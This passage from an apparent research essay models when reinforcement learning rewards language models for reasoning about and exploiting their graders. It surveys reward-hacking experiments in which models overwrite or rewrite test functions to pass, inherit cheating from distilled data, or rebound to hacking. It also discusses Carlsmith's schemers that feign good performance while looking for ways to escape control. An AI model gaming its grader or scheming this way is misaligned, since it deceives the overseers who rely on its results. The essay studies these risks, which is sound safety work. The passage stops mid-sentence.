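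The rule from the multiplication experiment suggests one way a cue could have this effect. Suppose that an exploit works on 2% of tasks and that updates on all tasks affect each other equally. If the model is equally likely to try the exploit on every task, the exploit's weighted share is 2%, far below any ordinary pass rate. If the model is fifty times as likely to try it where it works, the share is about 50%. As attempts elsewhere disappear, the share approaches 100%, even though the exploit still works on only 2% of tasks.

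In the break-even inequality, a better cue lowers m, the chance of a misfire in an honestly graded episode. The table shows the break-even frequency for different values of m. As before, the reasoning finds half of the exploitable errors, incurs a token penalty of 0.01 and has no other benefit. A successful exploit gains 1 − V, and a misfire loses V.

| Chance of a misfire | Honest attempts pass 50% of the time | Honest attempts pass 90% of the time |
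|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 83% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 58% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 32% |
| 0% | 4% | 20% |

If reasoning about the grader misfires in a fifth of honestly graded episodes, grader errors must be very frequent for training to favor it. If it hardly ever misfires, the threshold depends mostly on how many tokens the reasoning uses, and there are few misfires left for further honest grading to penalize. The table assumes that honest attempts pass equally often on exploitable and other tasks, but Rajan's data on SWE-bench contradict this.

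None of these experiments measured reasoning about the grader. The multiplication model wrote only two digits, and the planted errors in arithmetic rewarded particular words or approximate answers. Williams and colleagues did not have their model reason during training. When they later asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to explain its plans, it mostly justified harmful advice as good for the user, but they examined these explanations only qualitatively. The success of the favorite-color cue shows that a model can target a grader without any understanding of it.

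Reasoning about the grader could still help a model tell episodes apart where no simple cue exists. A model might infer from a task's wording that a person will only skim the result, or that hidden tests are probably thorough. If it attempts an exploit only after finding a likely weakness, and otherwise does the task normally, honestly graded episodes penalize its wrong guesses and the tokens it uses, but not the reasoning itself. The reasoning could also make things worse if it leads the model to see weaknesses that don't exist.

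The token penalty limits how far the 2% result applies to such a model. With the starting values and exploitable errors in 2% of episodes, reasoning about the grader in every episode would gain an average of 0.005 and lose 0.01 to the penalty, a net loss even if it never misfired. A habit that responds directly to a cue such as a favorite color could earn the same 0.005 without the penalty.

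## What the extra reasoning costs in tokens

The earlier calculations use 0.01 as a placeholder for the reward lost to the extra reasoning. This would be the loss if the reasoning took 200 tokens and the developer deducted 0.05 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. Published penalties range from zero to several times this rate, and extra tokens can lower reward even without a penalty.

### How tokens affect the reward

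Developers pay for every token a model writes, but that expense affects training only if it changes the reward. In one experiment in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained a model to write queries for a recommendation system, rewarding only quality. Quality rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, and the median length of the reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens.

The most direct way to make length affect the reward is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, but a token limit can also do it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkPrune, which cuts every attempt off at a fixed length and grades what is there. An attempt that finishes well within the limit can run 200 tokens longer without losing any reward. But if 1% of attempts would have passed and finish less than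 200 tokens before the limit, adding 200 tokens to every attempt lowers the average reward by 0.01, the same amount as the placeholder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar rule, under which an attempt that uses up its token budget gets no credit for correctness. In *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent gets half credit for an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit.

Reasoning about the grader can also use tokens the model needs for the task. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model solves several problems within one shared token budget. Suppose there are five problems, and extra reasoning raises the chance of passing one of them by 10 percentage points. If all five answers still fit, the average reward rises by 0.02. If the reasoning leaves no room for an answer that had a 60% chance of being correct, the model also loses 0.12, so the average reward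 falls by 0.10.

Slow attempts can also have less influence on training without losing any reward. Beam's developers discard attempts that miss a deadline. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a related problem: when training does not wait for every attempt to finish, short attempts arrive first and dominate the early batches. DeepSeek's system can discard some of these short attempts to compensate.

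### Carlsmith's argument about speed costs

In 2023, Carlsmith discussed "speed costs" as a reason training might select against schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its aims and check whether it could escape human control yet. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this extra reasoning could count against a schemer. It could lower the reward, or training could favor faster computation even when the reward is the same. Only lost reward belongs in c, so a bias toward speed would need its own term in the break-even inequality. The early batches in DeepSeek's training show something similar to such a bias, although it comes from scheduling rather than from how gradient descent works.

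People who worry most about schemers tend to expect the extra reasoning to be short. A capable model could easily notice that performing well serves its goals, and it might easily tell real opportunities from traps. It could also store its conclusion instead of working it out again, or do this reasoning in parallel with the task. Carlsmith finds this argument more convincing for the decision to perform well than for the search for opportunities, which a schemer may have to repeat while people are trying to trick it.

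He roughly estimates that deciding to perform well uses 0.1% of a network's available computation, assuming the network can perform about 10,000 steps in sequence on an input and the decision takes ten of them. The same share of a 10,000-token attempt would be 10 tokens, or 0.0005 at the placeholder rate.

Even a slowdown this small could decide whether training favors a schemer if the benefit of scheming is smaller still. Carlsmith says a schemer can have a simpler goal, which he estimates might save 0.0001% of a model's parameters, so he guesses that the slowdown outweighs this benefit. But he also thinks both could be too small to matter unless training optimizes very hard, and he calls the room for such small inefficiencies "slack".

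Carlsmith mainly compares schemers with models that seek reward directly, and those models also think about their graders. The 0.1% covers only the additional reasoning a schemer does, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning about the grader takes in total. It is more useful here to distinguish conclusions a model can store from checks it must repeat. A model can store the conclusion that it should satisfy the grader, but it has to examine an unfamiliar task to guess what the tests will miss.

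Another of his arguments applies here, though he puts little weight on it. Someone who loves stacking bricks may do it better than someone who stacks them for money, because the enthusiast has developed tastes and rules of thumb suited to the work. Similarly, a model whose habits are directed at the task might outperform one that works backward from the reward.

### From published penalties to a value of c

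Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, publish a complete penalty. They add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, and use the reward

r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

An extra 200 tokens beyond the target lower the reward by 0.06, six times the placeholder. Below the target, they raise it by 0.06, as would any other text of that length. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses a penalty of the same form with targets such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) also uses it, with targets of up to 16,384 tokens, then switches to a version that sets only a maximum.

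Other developers penalize only long answers. In the 30-billion-parameter experiments in *ReSPO* (2026), there is no deduction for the first 4,096 tokens, after which it rises steadily to 1 at 8,192 tokens. An extra 200 tokens in that range reduce the reward by 0.049. A correct answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1, so on the 0-to-1 scale used here the reduction is 0.024. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes a similar penalty that applies as an answer nears the length cutoff.

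DeepSeek does not publish the size of its length penalty, but the math behind it allows a rough estimate. DeepSeek trains the model at several effort levels and deducts more per token at the lower ones, up to a cap. Below the cap, an attempt is at its best length when one more token of reasoning would raise the chance of solving the problem by exactly as much as the penalty would lower the reward. At this length, replacing 200 tokens of useful reasoning with reasoning about the grader lowers the expected reward about as much as adding 200 tokens to the attempt.

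On MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 0.0014 per 200 tokens. The average penalty for 200 tokens would be about the same if the model always chose the best length, but it probably doesn't. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, responses at least doubled in length while accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

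The table puts these costs into the break-even inequality, with the other starting values unchanged.

| Penalty | Cost of 200 extra tokens | Break-even f | Break-even f without misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L1*, beyond the target length | 0.06 | 31% | 24% |
| *ReSPO*, beyond 4,096 tokens | 0.024 | 18% | 10% |
| Placeholder | 0.01 | 12.7% | 4% |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, rough estimate | 0.0014 | 9.6% | 0.6% |
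| *ReSPO*, within 4,096 tokens | 0 | 9.1% | Any above zero |

Misfires alone keep the threshold at 9.1% in this example. The *L1* figure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose responses were limited to 4,000 tokens in training, so 200 tokens are a substantial part of an answer. DeepSeek's estimate is probably a better guide for models that write tens of thousands of tokens per task.

Developers also have a reason not to set c too high. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) tested two reward settings with an explicit length penalty. In both, the model learned to write as little as possible and its accuracy fell to zero. A fixed token budget avoided this because it did not penalize tokens within the budget.

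### Penalties that depend on the other attempts

A length penalty can reduce reward much more on some tasks than on others. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) deducts reward only from successful attempts that are long for their group, and only if the group's pass rate is above a threshold. This leaves the model free to explore on hard tasks. It also makes c zero on tasks where honest attempts seldom pass, which is where an exploit would increase reward the most. If the model starts using the exploit more often, the pass rate may rise above the threshold, and the penalty then applies.

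Lewis-Lim and colleagues also use a length penalty from the developers of the Kimi models. It compares each attempt's length with the shortest and longest in its group. If the attempts range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, making a correct one 200 tokens longer lowers its reward by 5% of the penalty's full weight. If they range from 2,000 to 2,400 tokens, the same increase lowers the reward by 50% of the full weight.

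In *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for a model called Metis-1.6, a correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and 0.5 if it is longer. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are correct, half of them longer than the median. The average reward is 0.56, so training discourages the six long correct answers, which earn only 0.5. This happens whenever more than two thirds of the attempts are correct. If the lengths of correct answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, an extra 200 tokens would push about 8% of them past the median, lowering their average reward by 0.04.

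Standard GRPO can have a similar effect even with a very small penalty. When every attempt in a group passes, the rewards differ only in length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, 200 extra tokens lower an attempt's advantage by 0.2, whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.0005 per 1,000 tokens. In a group with four passes and four fails, the placeholder penalty of 0.01 lowers the advantage by only about 0.02. Under a pass/fail grader, training therefore discourages extra reasoning most on tasks the model already solves. *FrogNano* avoids this by discarding groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, even if their length penalties differ.

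*FrogNano* also has a penalty that weakens as attempts grow. Beyond a free allowance of N tokens, a successful attempt of n tokens earns

1 − α × ln(n/N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Adding 200 tokens costs about half as much in a 20,000-token attempt as in a 10,000-token one.

If a judge catches an exploit, Beam's developers remove the credit for correctness but keep the length deduction, so the exploit earns the same as a failed attempt of equal length.

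### How the cost could shrink

A model could save tokens by reasoning about its grader only when something in the task suggests a weakness. Doing so in a tenth of episodes would reduce the average cost from 0.01 to 0.001. Models can learn to change how much they reason in response to a cue in the prompt. On mathematics, Aggarwal and Welleck's model came within about 3% of the requested length on average, and DeepSeek's model wrote two to three times as much when the effort setting rose from 25 to 100. But these cues were explicit instructions about length, and training rewarded the models for following them. Signs of a weak grader would usually be subtler, and looking for them could take tokens too.

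Training could also shorten the reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), training with length pressure cut a small Qwen model's average response from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,000. If reasoning about the grader shrank in proportion, 200 tokens would become about 100. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training under a fixed token budget greatly improved results at small budgets, so models can learn to do more within a given length. Both studies concern reasoning in general. Metagaming has also become more common during training while the length of the reasoning stayed flat, which suggests that it need not make attempts longer.

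Finally, a model might stop writing the reasoning out. A length penalty that counts only tokens would then not penalize the reasoning, although the model might find fewer grader errors. Carlsmith's points about stored conclusions and parallel processing explain how this could happen, but they are not evidence that it does. A model that stored only a fixed response to certain tasks and no longer considered the grader would have a separately learned exploit.

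Experiments on other kinds of reasoning have had mixed results. In training RecGPT-Mobile-V2, a length penalty that applied regardless of answer quality first cut the median reasoning to 6 tokens, with quality at 72.8%, close to the best results without the penalty. With further training, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%. The model could apparently do without most of its written reasoning, but not all of it.

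Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning still reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models hints about a user's opinions, or misleading remarks in medical questions, and had a monitor read only the reasoning. Models trained to be brief mostly acknowledged these influences about as often as before, although the acknowledgments could become less reliable under very heavy compression. The researchers note that an acknowledgment may take only a sentence. Reasoning about a grader could similarly shrink to a remark that the tests probably skip impossible dates. The penalty for a 20-token remark would be only 0.001 at the placeholder rate.

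## How a rarely tried way of reasoning gets reinforced

Training can reinforce a 20-token remark about the grader only if the model sometimes writes one. In the equations of *Rate or Fate?*, an answer that starts with exactly zero probability stays there however long training lasts. Language models rarely give a sensible line of thought exactly zero probability, so the practical question is how long a rare one takes to become common.

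### How rarity multiplies

The starting propensity, p0, is the probability, before training, that the model reasons about its grader in an episode. Suppose that p0 is 1 in 10,000 and that 2% of episodes contain an exploitable grader error. If the model is no more likely to reason about the grader in those episodes than in others, the reasoning can increase the reward by exploiting an error in at most 2 episodes per million. If the model finds half of those errors, the reasoning increases the reward in 1 episode per million.

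In a run with 256 attempts per step, the model would reason about its grader roughly once every 39 steps. It would do so in an episode with an exploitable error only about once every 1,950 steps. In the other episodes where it reasoned about the grader, it would use up tokens and risk a misfire.

Rarer grader errors lower the average gain from reasoning about the grader and can turn it into a loss, as the break-even inequality shows. How often the model tries this reasoning doesn't change its average gain, but if the model rarely tries it, training takes longer to reinforce or discourage it and may end before doing so.

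### The waiting time under two idealized updates

Let Δ be the average reward of attempts that reason about the grader minus the average reward of attempts that don't. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about the grader, with initial value p0. If Δ is positive and constant, the time until p reaches one half depends on the update rule.

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, has

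rate of change of p = Δ · p(1 − p)

Under this rule, the log-odds of the reasoning, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at the constant rate Δ. They start at about −ln(1/p0) and equal zero when p is one half, so p reaches one half after a time of about ln(1/p0)/Δ.

The other rule is plain gradient ascent on a single parameter θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward rises by Δ · p(1 − p) per unit of θ, so θ grows at that rate. A change in θ changes p by another factor of p(1 − p), which gives

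rate of change of p = Δ · p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from p0 to one half gives a wait of

[1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / Δ

For a small p0, the wait under gradient ascent is about 1/(p0·Δ). With Δ = 1 and p0 = 1 in 10,000, the wait is 9.2 under replicator dynamics and about 10,000 under gradient ascent. These times are in units of one over the learning rate, not training steps, but their ratio is meaningful. With Δ = 0.01, they become 920 and about a million.

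Gradient ascent is slower because a strategy affects the parameter only through the attempts that use it. When one attempt in 10,000 uses it, the update is 10,000 times smaller than if every attempt did. The reasoning appears in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 for about 90% of the wait, so a developer watching for it would see very little until near the end.

### Which rule is nearer to practice

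Published analyses of training algorithms favor gradient ascent over replicator dynamics. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study policies that give each action its own parameter. Under the standard policy gradient, an action's parameter changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so a rare action gains slowly however good it is. *Rate or Fate?* compares GRPO to natural selection, but its equation for GRPO also contains the square of p(1 − p), while replicator dynamics contains only the first power.

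GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens the wait. Suppose a strategy always passes and all other attempts fail. When the strategy is rare, rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the strategy's advantage. For very large groups, the solution in *Rate or Fate?* implies a wait of about 2/√p0, or 200 for a p0 of 1 in 10,000.

Real groups are too small for the large-group formula to apply. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65, while the formula would give 100. Most groups contain no success and produce no update. The wait is therefore proportional to 1/p0 again.

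| Update rule, with Δ = 1 | p0 of 1 in 100 | p0 of 1 in 10,000 | p0 of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 44 | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 108 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The division helps much more when the gain is small. In groups where all honest attempts tie, the size of the gain cancels, so the wait stays near 3,800 even if the gain is 0.01, compared with a million under plain gradient ascent.

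The table ignores the effects of shared weights and how optimizers such as Adam rescale updates. It therefore indicates how the wait depends on p0, but it is a poor estimate of how many steps a real run would take.

### When a more familiar strategy gets there first

A rare strategy can also fall behind a slightly worse one that starts out more common. Mei and Osband give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and have starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. By the formula above, the parameter of the 0.9 action at first rises more than four times as fast as that of the best action, because the model tries it five times as often. Training moves toward the 0.9 action and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. In the same way, honest work that a model already does fairly well could become dominant before the advantage of reasoning about the grader has much effect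 on training.

Mei and Osband propose an update that gives more weight to actions that are both successful and unlikely, and it escapes much faster from the same start. Their bound on the escape time contains a logarithm of the starting probabilities, but it also divides by the combined probability of everything except the dominant action, so it is still large if all the alternatives are rare. The method mainly removes the effect of bad actions, which otherwise make the dominant one look better than average.

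Geodesic simulates a similar competition between a hack that always earns a reward of 1 and faithful work that earns 0.8 on average. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns faithful work first and switches to the hack only after much more training. With exact gradients, the model always ends up using the strategy with the highest reward. With small batches, some runs learn the hack early from a starting point where exact gradients would have delayed it.

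### When the hacked share grows

In these examples the exploit gets more reward than honest work. If the grader passes both, they get the same reward, and which one spreads depends on how the updates interact. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a condition for this case. It divides responses into correct answers (G), hacks (H), which are wrong answers the grader accepts, and rejected answers (N). The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks.

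Each group has an average score, written s_G, s_H or s_N. This is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The paper calls the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. For example, training a model to pay closer attention to the visible tests might improve its honest programs, but improve its special-casing of those tests even more. When leakage is negative, learning to answer correctly displaces the hacks.

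The second term is hack bias. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so this term is never negative and grows with q.

The condition is easiest to see when each group has its own parameter and nothing else connects them. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half. Whichever kind of accepted answer starts out more common becomes more common still. If a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and hacks it once in 10,000 attempts, q is 0.05% and will shrink. On a very hard problem, where correct answers occur once in 100,000 attempts, a hack at the same rate makes up 91% of accepted answers and its share will grow.

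The threshold moves when the groups share parameters. In the paper's simulations, simple policies began training with hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With a starting share of 0.1, correctness and reward both improved. With 0.3, the hacked share and reward both rose, while correctness improved and then declined. With 0.5, correctness declined throughout training.

The condition implies a feedback loop: because the model generates its own training examples, a growing hacked share strengthens hack bias, which favors further growth. Hack bias cannot start the loop, however, because it is negligible when q is 0.05%. The share of a rarely tried hack can therefore grow only if leakage is positive or almost zero. Leakage also changes as the model learns, so growth at one point in training does not guarantee growth later.

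The condition assumes exact gradient ascent and a grader that never rejects correct answers, and it does not include GRPO's division. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates.

### Exploits inherited from another model

A model can get its first exploits from text that another model wrote. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic game where they combined a list of numbers to reach a target. The answer went in one file and the test in another. The models could edit both, so they could rewrite the test to always pass or change the target to a number they could reach.

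Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini (distillation). They kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% (about 190) in which o4-mini cheated. After fine-tuning, the six models still hacked at a rate close to zero. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began to hack, and their rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

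The cheating examples, rather than distillation in general, seem to have caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition. The examples also seem to have shaped which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test when trained with them, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered hacking without distillation, always changed the target.

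In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models trained with 5% hacks began hacking last. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of hacks affected only how quickly the model learned to hack, since all three versions ended up hacking about 80% of the time. For the two Qwen models, the 5% version also ended up hacking less often. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19%, compared with about 60% without any distillation. The mostly honest examples may have made honest work more competitive, so the outcome does not depend only on how many hacks a model has seen.

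### Failed attempts and scarce honest reward

Frequent attempts at an exploit do not reinforce it if they fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The models could overwrite the function that tested their programs, though the prompt did not suggest it.

From the first training step, the models overwrote the tests in many attempts, but usually with new tests that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, the models had mostly gone back to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on such hard problems. After about 25 steps, they began overwriting the tests again, this time with code that printed results without checking them. This worked and became the dominant strategy. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved only 1.2% of problems honestly.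 The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models.

The rebound depended on how much reward the models earned from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, a lower limit made the rebound happen earlier. Lower honest reward increases Δ. It also makes hacks a larger share of accepted answers, as the growth condition requires.

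The retreat shows why a model's early attempts don't reliably predict its later behavior. A clumsy exploit loses reward and becomes rarer, but a better version may persist at a low rate and spread later. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing output looks like from their honest attempts, although they did not test this.

### An exploit that starts near zero

In another benchmark built on LeetCode problems, the prompt named the test function, and a model could exploit this by replacing the function with its own. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of attempts. In every run without countermeasures, hacking overtook correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. Afterward, the model hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct. Training without the loophole left hacking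 at about 0%.

Each step contained 256 attempts, so at the starting rate the model tried the exploit about once every four or five steps. If the rate had not risen, the model would have tried it fewer than 25 times in 100 steps. A small number of successes was evidently enough to reinforce the exploit.

This gives a rough way to tell the two idealized updates apart. If hacking had started at 1 attempt in 10,000 in the same setup, replicator dynamics would predict a wait of roughly 105 to 130 steps, and plain gradient ascent roughly 700 to 900. The runs lasted 200 steps, so hacking should emerge under replicator dynamics but not under plain gradient ascent.

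The loophole was present in every problem. If it had been present in only 2% of them, the exploit would at first have succeeded at most about once every 217 steps, and the whole run was shorter than that.

### Knowledge planted in documents

Developers may also give a model the idea of an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, in some versions mixed with ordinary text. It then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits worked. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the study's method and reproduce it with open models at the UK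 AI Security Institute.

Because Anthropic supplied knowledge of the exploits, its result does not show how often a model would come up with them alone. The reproduction by Golechha and colleagues also suggests that a model can know about an exploit without being inclined to use it. They used about 70,000 documents to teach four models about three exploits. Before reinforcement learning, the documents mostly did not make the models more likely to hack unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

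In two runs per model with the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack during reinforcement learning and neither GPT-OSS model did. This may be because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's training, while the Olmo models started from earlier checkpoints. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. All four also learned to hack when the researchers accidentally combined such prompts with the documents. Describing the exploits in the task prompt apparently made the models more likely to try them than documents seen earlier did.

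### From exploits to reasoning about the grader

A rarely tried way of reasoning follows the same arithmetic as a rarely tried exploit, since the model has to try either one before it can be reinforced. Geodesic extends its mathematical model to hidden motives and shows that the equations stay the same. When a habit and reasoning about the grader earn the same reward, as in the date example, whichever is more common at the start tends to prevail. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which language models behaved similarly, but the researchers had fine-tuned the competing motives into them.

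The experiments on exploits are weaker evidence, because an exploit can spread without any visible reasoning about the grader. In the LeetCode benchmark, Qwen3-4B had its reasoning mode turned off. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a hack. Wu and Tang compared their models' internal activity with directions that represent shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. Hacking correlated most strongly with the shortcut direction, which suggests opportunism more than careful thought about the grader. But these were small models, and a correlation with internal activity doesn't establish what caused the behavior.

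Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B fails to find a solution, reasons that overriding the test suite would guarantee a pass, and then overrides it. After training on the arithmetic game, three models also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. On HumanEval, the models wrote the expected answers into their solutions instead of rewriting the test, so they had learned something broader than one trick. They may have learned to reason about tests or to take shortcuts in general, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two.

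A model may also start out more likely to think about its grader than to try a specific exploit, such as redefining a test function. The exploit requires a particular idea, whereas the model can think about its grader in many ways and on almost any task. Prompts can make such thoughts common, as they did when researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests. A p0 of 1 in 10,000 may therefore be far too low for coding tasks that mention tests, but reasonable for tasks that give no sign of grading.

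Thinking about the grader affects reward less directly than using a working exploit. Rewriting a test succeeds almost every time once a model knows how, while a thought about the grader helps only if it leads to a better-scoring output. Thinking about the grader therefore likely has a smaller Δ and takes longer to be reinforced from the same p0. The equations in *Physics of RL* directly describe reasoning about reward and suggest that more varied training tasks can make up for a low p0, but nobody has tested them on a language model.

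## When reasoning about the grader beats learning each exploit separately

A model that reasons about the grader can find flaws that its existing habits don't exploit, and each success could make it more likely to reason that way on other tasks. With enough variety in training, this kind of reasoning could go from rare to common. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, seems to be the only published work that models this process mathematically.

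The essay loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of tasks and then acts on that reasoning. In the comments, the author gives "What does the grader want?" as one form this reasoning could take, so the essay's model of reward-seeking also applies to reasoning about the grader.

### The quantities in the model

The essay divides training into environments, each with its own tasks and its own way of giving reward. In any environment, some attempts involve reasoning about reward and the rest do not:

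expected reward = p·S + (1 − p)·L

Here p is the share of attempts that involve the reasoning, S is their average reward, and L is the average reward of the other attempts. The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because it assumes that habits learned in one environment may not help much in another. The difference S − L is the skill gap.

Training changes all three quantities. If the skill gap is positive, p rises. S and L rise with practice, so each improves faster when more attempts use it, and both can eventually reach full reward. Learnability is how fast a quantity responds to training. Transfer is how much an update in one environment also changes the model's behavior in others.

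The following equations are a reconstruction from the essay's description. They assume plain gradient ascent on the expected reward, and they describe a single environment:

rate of change of the log-odds of p = a_p · p(1 − p)(S − L)

rate of change of the log-odds of S = a_S · p · S(1 − S)

rate of change of the log-odds of L = a_L · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

The three constants a_p, a_S and a_L are the learnabilities.

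### One environment

Suppose that the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts at first, and that these attempts earn 0.9 while the others earn 0.5. To keep the example simple, S stays at 0.9, and p and L are equally learnable.

The model practices its habits in 99% of attempts, while only the 1% that include reasoning about the grader can reinforce that reasoning. By the time the habits also earn 0.9, the reasoning has lost its advantage, and its share of attempts has risen only from 1% to 1.02%.

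According to the essay, reasoning about the grader can beat habits in a single environment in two ways. Either it starts with an advantage and habits improve slowly, or it starts without one but improves quickly enough to overtake them. In the example, habits would have to improve about 59 times more slowly than they do.

One reader of the essay suggested that reasoning about the grader might improve quickly, because a model that thinks explicitly about reward might discover effective strategies even if it does so badly at first. But the reader also thought it quite plausible that motives suited to one context would make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn.

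### Many identical environments

Now suppose there are N environments like this one, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully between them but habits do not. The log-odds of the reasoning then change N times as fast relative to those of the habits. The table shows how common the reasoning is by the time the habits earn as much reward as it does.

| Number of environments | Share of attempts with the reasoning |
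|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 30 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 59 | 65% |
| 70 | Almost 100% |

The change is abrupt because the reasoning gets more practice as it becomes more common. At 70 environments, habits almost stop improving before they catch up with the reasoning, because hardly any attempts still use them.

Critical diversity is the essay's term for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. With a cutoff of half of all attempts, it is 59 here for a starting propensity of 1 in 100. It rises to 572 for 1 in 1,000 and 5,694 for 1 in 10,000. When the starting propensity is ten times lower, each environment reinforces the reasoning about a tenth as much, so reward-seeking needs about ten times as many environments to win.

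If the total number of attempts is fixed, adding environments gives the model less practice with each exploit but the same amount of practice reasoning about the grader. Reasoning therefore keeps its advantage for longer. But each attempt is no more informative than before, so this reasoning, which is rare at first, still takes time to become common.

The result depends heavily on how training treats rare behavior. Under replicator dynamics, the critical diversity for the same three starting propensities would be only 3, 4 and 5. The essay loosely compares its equations to replicator dynamics, but it also reports that critical diversity plotted against starting propensity is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, which fits the gradient-ascent version better.

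### Varied environments

Real training tasks differ from one another, so the essay also simulates environments that differ. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and transfer between environments weakens with distance. Starting propensities, skills and learnabilities vary randomly across environments. The simulations cover up to 10,000 environments, arranged in three ways.

Critical diversity again rises as the starting propensity falls, with similar slopes in all three arrangements. The number of environments means little in itself, because the distances in each arrangement were rescaled to make the critical diversity match at one reference point. The result also depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skills.

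If habits transfer even slightly between environments, variety may never be enough. In the example with a starting propensity of 1%, if an update to a habit in one environment has 1% as much effect on the habits in every other environment, the critical diversity rises from 59 environments to 139. At 2%, the reasoning can never be learned more than 50 times as fast as the habits. It needs to be learned 58.4 times as fast, so no number of environments is enough.

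### Many small errors or one large one

The essay does not discuss grader errors specifically, so this is an inference from its model, with one change. Suppose each environment has a different grader error worth g, and the model can collect g either by reasoning about the grader or by using a separately learned exploit. If the model uses that exploit in a share k of the attempts where it doesn't reason about the grader, the reasoning has an average advantage of g(1 − k) over those attempts.

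Both the reasoning and the exploit now learn from the same reward. A larger g speeds up both equally, so it does not affect which becomes common first. What matters is the number of different errors and how often the model tries each strategy at the start. The reasoning wins if the number of errors exceeds roughly

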